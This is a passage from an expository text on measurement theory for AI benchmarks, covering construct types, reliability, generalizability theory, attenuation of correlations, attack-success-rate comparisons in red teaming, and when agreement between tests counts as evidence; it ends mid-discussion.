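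Suppose one baby gets 0 for colour, 1 for muscle tone and 2 for each of the other three signs. Another gets 2 for colour and muscle tone but only 1 for heart rate, breathing and reflexes. Both have an Apgar score of 7. *The Apgar score and race* explains that colour lags behind heart rate and breathing, so poor colour with a strong heart rate and good breathing means the baby is improving. The second baby's pattern may mean trouble has just begun. Someone who treated the signs as reflective indicators might attribute the mismatch between them to measurement error and drop colour from the score, losing the information that separates the two babies.

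Medical researchers have built this distinction into their standards. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* reports that experts agreed that correlations among a questionnaire's items are relevant only if the items are reflective. The later *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures* likewise checks how items relate to one another only for reflective questionnaires.

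The same distinction applies to AI benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats mathematical reasoning as a reflective construct. If the problem sets MATH and FrontierMath both measure it, their scores should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with scores on a history quiz. Safety is harder to treat this way. Suppose an evaluator defines a safe system as one that refuses to help with crimes, protects private data and does not invent medical facts. A developer could improve any one of these without changing the others, so the three scores might not correlate across models even if every test worked perfectly. Researchers have found only weak agreement among safety benchmarks, but this is evidence against the benchmarks only if their scores should share a cause.

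For formative constructs, agreement still matters, but only between measurements of the same component. Two tests of whether a model protects private data should agree with each other, even if neither agrees with a test of medical accuracy. In the demeaning-text example, comparisons to animals and comparisons to diseases don't have to appear in the same outputs, but two annotators who count the animal comparisons in one output should get similar numbers.

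### Choosing between the two models

A developer whose safety tests disagree could exploit this distinction by declaring safety formative after seeing the results. The evaluator should therefore choose between a formative and a reflective model before seeing the correlations, and give a reason that does not depend on them. Research on newborns in drug withdrawal shows how hard it is to justify the choice afterwards. *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development* argues for a formative model partly because the items on existing scales correlate weakly. But the paper acknowledges that withdrawal causes the symptoms, which suggests a reflective model. The correlations could also be weak because some items are poor signs of withdrawal.

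Strong correlations between indicators do not show which way the causation runs either. *Indexing vs. Measuring* (Stenner, Stone and Burdick, 2009) discusses a medical scale of functional independence that covers activities such as walking and bathing. Patients' scores fit a statistical model that researchers use for reflective indicators. Yet helping a patient to walk and bathe makes the patient more independent, so the activities seem to cause the construct. The paper recommends forming a theory of what causes the scores and testing it with an experiment. An AI developer could train a model to protect private data and see whether its other safety scores improve too. If only the privacy score changes, the components of safety are probably separate. If all the scores rise, the tests may share a cause, although the training may also have taught the model something about the tests' common format.

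The choice also affects how to combine the scores. Avila and colleagues explain that simple addition suits reflective indicators because their random errors tend to cancel out. With formative indicators, the weights express how much each part matters, and a high score on one part can hide a low score on another. Benchmark designers often set weights without intending to. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* points out that MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Averaging over all the questions therefore gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry, though nobody has shown that it is that much better an indicator of general intelligence. Suppose one model gets 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right, while another gets 70% and 95%. Averaged over all 2,066 questions, the first model scores 84% and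 the second 74%. If the two subjects count equally, the first scores 70% and the second 82.5%.

Researchers can avoid arbitrary weights by choosing those that best predict some outcome, but the weights then depend on the outcome. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* discusses socioeconomic status, which researchers build from income, education and occupation. The weights that best predict life expectancy may differ from those that best predict happiness, so two studies can use the same name for different measures. The paper argues that this is acceptable if researchers treat each total as made for a stated purpose. For AI, this would mean reporting a score for "safety, weighted to predict security breaches" instead of one for safety in general. That label is less convenient for a headline, but other researchers could check the prediction. Evaluators could also report the lowest component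 score, since a total can hide a serious weakness that would rule the system out for some buyers. According to *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room*, the five signs in Virginia Apgar's score for newborns are not equally important, but she left them unweighted so that staff could easily work out the score while caring for the baby.

VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, argues that data will often violate the assumptions of both the reflective and formative models, because the reality behind a construct usually has several dimensions, each with its own effects. Mathematical reasoning could be like this, since contest problems may require algebra, a search through possible cases and careful arithmetic, in proportions that vary between benchmarks. Two good benchmarks could then correlate only moderately. The evaluator would learn more from measuring each skill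 separately than from arguing about whether the total is reflective or formative.

### Where definitions fail

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are widely used benchmarks of whether language models reproduce stereotypes. Both defined a stereotype only in general terms and then relied on crowdworkers, who had to use their own understanding of the word. Wallach and colleagues note that the workers could disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Liu and colleagues quote one resulting item from CrowS-Pairs: "Afghanistan shares a border with Pakistan. Most people there are Muslim." Both sentences are true, so a model's preference for them over an alternative does not necessarily show that it tends to produce harmful stereotypes. With an explicit definition, the workers would have known whether to include such items.

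Mathematical reasoning has the opposite problem because it has several definitions. MATH was built to measure problem-solving, while FrontierMath was built out of interest in what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Some benchmarks score only the final answer, and others also score whether each step is correct or redundant. A model that reaches the right answer through unnecessary steps would do well on the first kind of benchmark but lose marks on the second. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) adds that people also measure mathematical ability for different reasons. An engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular product, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. It cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition or none at all. When two benchmarks use different definitions,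 a low correlation between them may simply reflect that difference.

Even a concept that sounds simple can require several decisions to define. To measure whether a model repeats its training data, an example Wallach and colleagues discuss, evaluators have to decide how long a repeated passage must be and whether a translation counts. If a model reproduces 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book, it has repeated its training data under a 30-token minimum but not under a 50-token minimum.

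Differences like these can make published comparisons meaningless, as Chouldechova and colleagues show for *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Testers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which they got the system to comply, and people compare these rates to decide which system is safer or which attack method works better. But each rate is an *estimate*, a number calculated from a sample. People want to compare *estimands*, the quantities in the wider population that the estimates are supposed to approximate. Medical researchers would not compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one, however large the samples, because these are different estimands.

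Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of this kind in a published study, which reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. For the first method, the testers had collected 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one. For the second, they had judged a single response. Suppose a system complies with a request 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is

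1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The success rate would be about 98% if testers needed only one success in 392 attempts, but 1% if they made a single attempt. The olympiad score likewise rose from 75% to 90% when one correct attempt out of four was enough. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore does not show which method is better.

Comparing two attack success rates can also mislead when their estimands match. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had classed as harmful because they concerned political activities. Complying would clearly have violated the relevant company's policy in one case, seven cases were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Answering the two acceptable requests raises a system's attack success rate, even though it doesn't violate the policy.

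The judge that decides which attacks succeeded may also make different errors on different systems. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it labels as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Out of 100 responses from the first system, the judge correctly labels 38 of the 50 real successes and mislabels 8 failures as successes. For the second system, it correctly labels 45 successes and mislabels 15 failures. The second system looks less safe only because the judge misses fewer of its real successes and labels more of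 its failures as successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define success, the range of requests and the test conditions in advance, and report the judge's errors separately for each system. Statistical methods can correct for unequal error rates, but they cannot convert a rate based on one attempt into one based on 392. Readers often cannot make that conversion themselves unless the testers kept a detailed record of every attempt.

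## Reliability: how much a score moves when the system has not changed

Two testers who use the same requests, success criteria and number of attempts can still get different scores for the same system, because every score contains some random error. In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E, and reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. To estimate reliability, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as a repetition of the measurement.

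### What counts as a repetition

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that no single way of estimating reliability is right for every purpose. An examiner can estimate it by testing pupils twice and correlating the two sets of scores. Giving the same test a few days apart shows how stable the scores are over time. Giving two tests of the same design on the same day shows how much the scores depend on the particular questions. Giving the second of those tests on a different day captures both kinds of error, so the correlation will usually be lower.

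The same choice arises with language models. If an evaluator turns off the randomness in a group of models and runs the same twenty olympiad problems twice, the scores will hardly change and reliability will look almost perfect. But this doesn't show whether twenty other problems would rank the models in the same order. Whatever the evaluator holds constant becomes part of T, and Lee and Harris warn that leaving out a relevant source of error tends to make reliability look higher than it is.

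### Where the error comes from

The chapter *Reliability* in Truong and Koyejo's *AI Measurement Science* (2026), the Stanford textbook that also contains *Validity*, imagines ten models whose ranking changes overnight although nobody has altered any of them. Several things could be responsible:

- *Choice of items.* A 200-item coding benchmark is one selection from all the coding problems that someone could have written. Another selection might favour a different model.
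- *Sampling randomness.* The partly random choice of words usually has a small effect on items scored simply right or wrong, and a larger one on summaries and essays.
- *Prompt wording.* Changing the order of the worked examples in a prompt can change which of two models scores higher, even with sampling turned off.
- *Output format.* A model may do well when it picks from four options and badly when it has to write the answer itself.
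- *Judge.* Human markers and LLM judges disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier marks.
- *Agent software.* An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The software around the model, or *scaffold*, gives it access to the tools and turns its text into actions. With a different scaffold, the same model may solve different tasks.

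The cause determines the remedy. More items will not help much if the judges disagree, for example.

Raw agreement between judges can also look better than it is. Suppose two judges each approve 90% of answers. If they did so at random, they would still agree 82% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

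If the judges actually agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Even a high kappa shows only that the judges are consistent with each other. Two LLM judges that both favour the first answer they see will often agree, and no reliability statistic based on their agreement will detect the bias.

### Separating the sources

Lee Cronbach, co-author of the 1955 paper on construct validity, and colleagues developed *generalizability theory* to separate several kinds of error at once. The simplest data for it come from a *crossed* design, in which every model answers every item and every judge scores every answer. If one judge gives all the models low marks, the judge is strict, but the ranking is unaffected. If the judge gives low marks to only one model, the ranking may change. For a design with nᵢ items and nⱼ judges, the reliability of the ranking is

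G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₘⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼ))

Here σ²ₘ is the variance from lasting differences between models. The next two terms measure how much the differences between models vary from item to item and from judge to judge, and σ²ₑ is the remaining variance, including chance. Adding items shrinks only the terms that contain nᵢ, and adding judges shrinks only those that contain nⱼ.

*Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), from NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, gives a teaching example in which people complete three tasks, each scored by two raters. Real differences between people have a variance of 0.25. After averaging over tasks and raters, the error variance is 0.05 for tasks, 0.02 for raters and 0.02 for the remainder, so reliability is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. Someone who cares about the scores themselves, and not just the ranking, must also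 count the difficulty of the tasks and the strictness of the raters, which add 0.03 to the error and lower reliability to 0.68.

A test designer can use the same numbers to plan the next test. Using six tasks instead of three would cut the error to 0.025 + 0.02 + 0.01 and raise the reliability of the ranking to about 0.82. Using four raters instead of two would raise it only to about 0.78. Doubling the number of tasks is the better use of money here unless tasks cost much more than raters.

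Evaluators also need repeated runs. When a model fails an item that weaker models solve, one attempt is not enough to tell whether it has a specific weakness or was unlucky. A few repeats can be enough. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fitted a statistical model to five attempts per task and got estimates close to those from 80 attempts. It also treated prompt templates as test items to estimate how much a system's performance varies with the prompt's wording.

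Some users want to measure the variation between runs itself. A company may prefer an agent that succeeds at the same tasks every day to one with a slightly higher average. Researchers at Princeton University, drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models, recommended in a comment on NIST's draft guidance that evaluations treat this kind of reliability as a separate objective. It is a property of the system, whereas measurement theory uses "reliability" for a property of the scores.

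### When the scaffold is part of the error

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalizability theory to almost 30,000 attempts at nine agent benchmarks, made by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. Using the same attempts, they found that reliability ranged across the benchmarks from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold), but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. The scaffold's contribution to a score counts as error when comparing models, but a customer choosing a complete system wants it included.

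Hardy and colleagues calculated that adding even an infinite number of similar tasks to any one of the nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of its model ranking by less than 0.1. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks across all nine benchmarks raised projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine in full cost over $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost about $8,100 and still reach a reliability of about 0.71.

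These projections have wide margins of error because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds and none had more than three. On Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between the model rankings from two scaffolds was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Pooling the benchmarks also changes what the score measures, which becomes how well models perform on agent tasks in general. A firm that only needs web navigation should not add tests of scientific programming just to make the score more reliable.

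### Accuracy on these items and on others like them

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 items correctly, for a score of 80%. If the items are a random sample from a larger population of similar items, the standard error of the score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. A rival that scores 83% may therefore be no better, although an evaluator can make a sharper comparison by looking at the two models item by item, since an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores.

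Whether 2.8 points is the right figure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model performs on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while *generalized accuracy* is how well it would perform across the wider population of similar questions.

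Two invented models show the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Model A always solves 160 of the 200 items and always fails the other 40. Model B has an 80% chance of solving any item on any attempt. After ten runs, A's benchmark accuracy is known exactly, because every run produces the same 80%. But a new set of 200 items might contain more that A cannot solve, so the standard error of its generalized accuracy is still 2.8 points. Model B's scores vary only by chance, so ten runs cut the standard error of both quantities to about 0.9 points.

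NIST found a milder version of this contrast in real data. The models it tested averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. On word problems about simple tables, the models answered repeated questions more consistently, but their success varied more between questions. The reverse was true when they judged whether logical arguments are valid. Repeating the same questions would therefore remove more of the error on the logic task, while the table task would benefit more from new questions.

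Evaluators usually calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST compared this formula with alternatives on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all questions similar to the benchmark's, but it makes the interval too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, the results don't establish which model would do better on new scientific questions. NIST also got narrower intervals from a *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together but requires more assumptions about the data.

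All the intervals for generalized accuracy assume that the benchmark's questions resemble a random sample from a wider population of questions. Memorisation breaks that assumption. The olympiad model that had memorised fifteen of twenty published problems would score 75%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 94%, but it might solve only 10% of new problems.

### How random error hides agreement between tests

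Random error also weakens the correlation between two tests, an effect known as *attenuation*. Lee and Harris trace classical test theory back to the psychologist Charles Spearman's work on this problem in 1904. If the errors on the two tests are independent of each other and of the true scores,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Independent errors make both standard deviations larger but add nothing to the covariance, so they pull the correlation toward zero.

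Suppose two reasoning benchmarks have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, and the true scores on them correlate at 0.9. The observed correlation will be about

0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.58

Even if the two benchmarks measured the same construct, the expected correlation would be only 0.65. If both had a reliability of 0.95, an observed correlation of 0.58 would imply a true correlation of about 0.61, and the benchmarks would clearly differ in what they measure. An evaluator therefore has to know how reliable two tests are before interpreting the correlation between them. The two panels that disagreed about whether a correlation of 0.6 was high enough might have settled part of their dispute by checking reliability first.

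Dividing the observed correlation by the square-root term gives an estimate of the true one, but the estimate depends on using accurate reliabilities. An evaluator who has only rerun the same items might use 0.95 for a test whose reliability across different items is 0.6, and would then correct far too little. The errors in the two benchmarks may also be related. For example, if one LLM judge scores both and always favours the same model's style, that bias raises the observed correlation. The correction can also produce impossible values. An observed correlation of 0.70 with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 gives a corrected value of 1.08, but a true correlation cannot exceed 1. Either the sample was too small to estimate the figures well, or one of the assumptions is wrong.

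### Why reliability depends on which models are compared

Reliability is a ratio, so it changes with the spread of ability among the test-takers. Lee and Harris contrast it with the *standard error of measurement*, which is the typical size of the random error in score points and depends much less on who takes the test.

If a benchmark has a standard error of 2.8 points for every model, its error variance is about 8. In a broad group of old and new models, true scores might have a standard deviation of 12 points, and so a variance of 144. Reliability is then 144/(144 + 8), or 0.95. Among a few similar frontier models, the standard deviation might be 2 points and the variance 4, so reliability falls to 4/(4 + 8), or 0.33. If a second benchmark has the same reliability as the first in each group, and true scores on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 in both groups, the observed correlation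 will be about 0.85 in the broad group and 0.30 among the frontier models.

The problem gets worse when models approach a perfect score. The *Reliability* chapter gives a formula for reliability at a particular level of ability, from item response theory:

reliability = 1 − 1/(I × σ²ₘ)

Here I is the sum of P(1 − P) over all items, P is the chance of a correct answer, and σ²ₘ is the variance of ability across models. With 200 items and σ²ₘ set to 1, a model with an 80% chance on every item has I = 32 and a reliability of 0.97. For a model with a 99% chance on every item, I is about 2 and reliability is about 0.5. A benchmark can therefore have high overall reliability but separate the strongest models poorly, and these are often the models that buyers and regulators most want to compare. Harder items would help separate them. Hardy and colleagues advise evaluators to estimate reliability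 again whenever the set of models changes.

Statistics calculated across many models can look more precise than they are if they treat related models as independent. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Many entries were modified versions of a few base models, so the leaderboard held far fewer independent models than entries. The submitter's identity accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than the model's architecture or its type of post-training and deployment. The submitters themselves did not necessarily cause these differences, since the submitter category also reflects differences in training and documentation.

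### Errors across the stages of an agent evaluation

Some agent evaluations have several stages, each with its own errors. One program may write the tasks, a language model may play the part of a customer, and another program or an LLM judge may score the result. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes that the damage multiplies:

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how closely the tasks match an ideal set for the construct, V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ is the chance-corrected agreement between the scoring method and an independent reference. In Caban's opening example, losses of 30%, 20% and 25% leave 42% of the "valid signal" (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75).

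Caban then estimated the three values for well-known benchmarks from published studies:

| Benchmark | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service), speakers of Standard American English | 0.62 | 0.88 | Undefined |
| τ-bench, speakers of African American Vernacular English | 0.62 | 0.80 | Undefined |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 0.72 | 1.00 | Undefined |
| SWE-bench (fixing software) | 0.59 | 1.00 | Undefined |
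| WebArena (using websites) | 0.97 | 1.00 | Not published |

The 0.62 comes from a finding that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. OSWorld, SWE-bench and WebArena get 1.00 for V₂ because they have no simulated users.

V₃ is undefined for three of the benchmarks because a fixed program scores them, so there is no second rater who could disagree. Such a program always gives the same answer the same score, but that score can be wrong. For example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". WebArena uses an LLM judge for some tasks, but nobody has published how well the judge agrees with human graders on that benchmark.

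Caban therefore shows the total for each of them only under assumed values of V₃. For τ-bench with speakers of Standard American English, the upper limit is 0.03 if V₃ is 0.05 and 0.27 if V₃ is 0.50. It passes 0.30, the level below which Caban recommends redesigning the evaluation, only if V₃ is above about 0.55. Whether the benchmark passes that level depends almost entirely on V₃, which nobody has measured.

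It also depends on the multiplication, which Caban presents as "a conceptual bound rather than a proved theorem" and which assumes that the faults at each stage are independent. Caban argues that the product remains an upper limit even when one company's models run every stage, because shared biases could only lower the true figure. But overlapping faults can raise it. Suppose the losses in the opening example are shares of 100 tasks. If the 20 tasks spoiled by the simulated user and the 25 scored wrongly are all among the 30 that were badly written, 70 sound tasks remain. If no task has more than one fault, 25 remain. Assuming independence gives 42, so the true figure can be higher or lower than the product.

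The three values Caban multiplies are also different kinds of quantity: a distance between two sets of tasks, a measure of matching outcomes, and a chance-corrected agreement rate. Caban does not derive what their product means. In the attenuation formula, by contrast, both reliabilities are shares of variance, and the result follows from stated assumptions about the errors. Some of Caban's inputs are also imprecise. The τ-bench rows combine a fault in the airline tasks with a study of simulated users in the retail tasks. The SWE-bench figure comes from the 41% of a leaderboard that changed when researchers added test cases, not the share of tasks that were faulty.

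The evidence about individual stages is firmer than the evidence for the formula. Evaluators can check stages without the formula by running a do-nothing agent, comparing simulated users with real ones, and having people re-mark a sample of results. Many researchers skip the re-marking or do not report it properly. Of 55 papers on AI evaluation that Caban examined, 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The proportion may be different across the field, because Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate particular failures and five of the 55 had no ratings of their own to check.

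## When agreement between indicators is evidence

Shared faults also matter when an evaluator compares several separate tests. Triangulation relies on tests that err for different reasons. If the tests share a fault, it can produce all the results, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

### The argument in terms of probability

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is good at mathematical reasoning. Suppose also that 80% of models that are good at it pass a certain test, as do 20% of those that are not, for example because they have memorised solutions. Dividing 80% by 20% gives 4, the *likelihood ratio* of a pass. If the model passes, the evaluator multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 1 by 4 to get odds of 4 to 1, which is an 80% probability that the model is good at mathematical reasoning.

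If the model then passes a second test with the same pass rates, the evaluator may be able to multiply the odds by 4 again, which would make them 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But this step requires the errors of the two tests to be independent given the truth. If we already know whether the model reasons well, its result on one test must not help us predict its result on the other. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, argue that this condition, not variety for its own sake, makes several sources of evidence better than one.

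Now suppose both tests took their problems from the same website. A weak model that has memorised the first set has probably memorised the second as well, so 80% of the weak models that pass the first test also pass the second. Then 16% of all weak models pass both (0.2 × 0.8), compared with 64% of good ones (0.8 × 0.8, if good models' errors are still independent). The likelihood ratio for two passes is 64/16, or 4, the same as for one. The second pass adds no evidence, although the second test is as good as the first when used alone.

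Complete independence is rare, and Kuorikoski and Marchionni treat it as an ideal that methods can approach by degrees. How independent two methods are also depends on the claim being tested. For example, fMRI brain scans track oxygen in the blood, while MEG scans track tiny electrical currents. If both show activity in a region, the region is probably active. They are much less independent as evidence of what the region does, because researchers using either method rely on the same assumptions about which mental functions belong where. Similarly, success on both multiple-choice and written versions of the same published problems is evidence that a model knows the answers, but not that it worked them out.

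### The argument as a formula

Suppose k indicators of mathematical reasoning each equal a model's true level plus an error. Every error has a variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of the k indicators then has an error variance of

σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

This follows from the variance of the summed errors, which consists of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging the errors divides that total by k².

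With five indicators and unrelated errors, the variance falls to 0.2σ². If ρ is 0.5, it falls only to 0.6σ², and no number of further indicators can bring it below 0.5σ²:

| Number of indicators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 2 | 0.50σ² | 0.60σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 5 | 0.20σ² | 0.36σ² | 0.60σ² |
| 20 | 0.05σ² | 0.24σ² | 0.53σ² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.50σ² |

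Two indicators with unrelated errors are as accurate as an unlimited number of indicators whose errors correlate at 0.5. An evaluator who has one benchmark usually gains more by adding one very different test than by adding a dozen similar benchmarks.

Shared errors also make indicators agree more. If true levels vary across models as much as the errors do, two indicators will correlate at 0.5 when their errors are unrelated and at 0.75 when their errors correlate at 0.5. Choosing the pair with the higher correlation would therefore give the less accurate average. The scores alone do not reveal ρ, the correlation between errors, because nobody observes the true levels and a shared error affects the scores in the same way as a shared ability.

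### Agreement that misled scientists

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave an influential version of the general argument in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), published in a volume honouring Donald Campbell, co-author of the 1959 paper on traits and methods. He called a result *robust* if it stays the same across several independent ways of reaching it. He borrowed his reasoning from engineering. If an argument has three steps, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the whole argument is sound 73% of the time (0.9³). If three independent arguments lead to the same conclusion, each with a 10% chance of failing, all three fail only once in a thousand times (0.1³).

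Wimsatt also described how this reasoning can go wrong. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, which is natural selection between whole groups of organisms. Almost all of them predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Yet when Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, group selection had strong effects, sometimes strong enough to overcome opposing selection between individuals. He went back to the models and found five biologically unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five.

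The beetle experiments did not settle how much group selection matters in nature, but the twelve models clearly supported each other much less than they had seemed to. The models were not independent, even though their creators included both supporters and sceptics of group selection. Wimsatt blamed biologists' shared habit of simplifying a group to a mere collection of individuals. Rival AI companies could likewise build benchmarks that all treat reasoning as the ability to find one short, correct answer.

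In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) adds a disputed case from electron microscopy, where several ways of preparing samples all showed a structure that scientists now consider an artefact. He also notes that scientists often calibrate new techniques against old ones, which makes later agreement between them less informative. This could easily happen with an LLM judge. If a developer adjusts a new judge until its marks match an older one's, the match results from the adjustment and does not confirm that either judge is right.

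### Is independence the right requirement?

Schupbach argues in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that probabilistic independence does not capture the kind of diversity that scientists need. One of his cases is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Seeing it in several types of pollen does not provide independent evidence that molecules cause it, because some vital force in all pollen could be responsible. But the observations do rule out the possibility that the motion is due to the peculiar shape of one type of pollen. On this view, a new method is valuable if it rules out an explanation that earlier methods left open.

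Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that results need to be independent only with respect to plausible shared causes of error, and they see the two accounts as compatible. Schupbach's version is easier for a benchmark builder to use because it doesn't require an estimate of ρ. Suppose a model scores 75% on twenty old olympiad problems. A similar score on twenty problems from another old contest would help rule out a lucky selection of problems but not memorisation, while a similar score on twenty new, unpublished problems would help rule out both.

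There are also exceptions to the rule that varied evidence is better than repeated evidence. Kuorikoski and Marchionni cite the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann on this point, and a simple case shows how an exception can arise. An evaluator has several new programs for checking proofs. Each has a 10% chance of working perfectly and a 90% chance of being broken, in which case it ignores the proof and approves 10% of the time at random. If one program approves a proof twice, the likelihood ratio in favour of the proof is

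(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1²) / (0.9 × 0.1²) ≈ 12

If two different programs approve it once each, the ratio is

[(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1)]² ≈ 4.5

If a broken program makes a fresh random error on every run, it will rarely approve the same proof twice, so a second approval is also evidence that the program works. But an LLM judge that always favours long proofs will approve the same bad proof repeatedly.

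### Taking a vote among doubtful methods

Critics of triangulation, such as the philosopher Robert Hudson, argue that an evaluator with one reliable method needs no others, and that an evaluator with only unreliable methods gains nothing by adding more. *Vindicating methodological triangulation* (Heesen, Bright and Zucker, 2016) answers with a model based on the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois's 1899 study of Philadelphia. Du Bois estimated each household's income from the family's own report, typical pay for its members' occupations, time lost from work and the appearance of the home. He distrusted all four methods, so he looked for an answer that most of them agreed on.

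In the model, three independent methods choose among four income brackets. Each has a 1/3 chance of choosing the right one and a 2/9 chance of choosing each of the others. A researcher who takes the most popular answer, and picks at random when there is a tie, is right 29 times in 81, or 35.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for any single method. With enough such methods, the vote is almost certain to be right. Voting can help even if two of the three methods are pure guesswork. If the third is always right but the researcher doesn't know which one it is, the vote is right 9 times in 16, compared with 8 times in 16 for one method picked at random.

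Heesen and colleagues left open how much correlated error would undo this advantage. In the last example, very little is enough. Suppose one of the guessing methods sometimes copies the other. Whenever it does, the two guessers outvote the reliable method unless they happen to be right, so the vote succeeds only a quarter of the time. If copying happens in a share c of cases, the vote's overall success rate is

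9/16 − 5c/16

This falls below 8/16 when c exceeds 1/5. Similarly, two benchmarks with the same leaked problems could outvote a sound third one.

In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin objects that the voting rule makes a researcher gamble when the methods disagree, and calculates that withholding judgement has a higher expected utility for someone who does not know which method to trust. An evaluator writing a report can follow this advice more easily than a regulator who must approve or block a system by a deadline.

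Stegenga thinks disagreement is the normal case. His example is how influenza spreads. Doctors' experience and the pattern of outbreaks suggested close contact, while mathematical models, some animal experiments and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane suggested that the virus travels through the air. The variety of evidence did not settle the question because scientists had no agreed way to combine it. In such cases, he writes, robustness is "worse than useless". Kuorikoski and Marchionni answer that contrary evidence can lower the probability of a claim just as agreement raises it, provided scientists have some idea of how much weight to give each source. Without that, they also recommend suspending judgement. Their reply defends the principle that agreement is evidence, but it does not help an evaluator who has two conflicting benchmarks and no basis for weighting them.

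### What makes errors correlate in AI tests

Contamination is the most obvious cause of misleading agreement between benchmarks, since a model that has seen one set of published problems has probably seen others. A shared answer format is another cause, because a model that is good at spotting implausible options gains marks on multiple-choice tests in any subject.

When several benchmarks use the same judge, its errors can also affect all of them, and using a different judge for each may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures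 were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Some of the agreement could come from faulty questions, because two models that both give the right answer will appear to have made the same error if the official answer is wrong.

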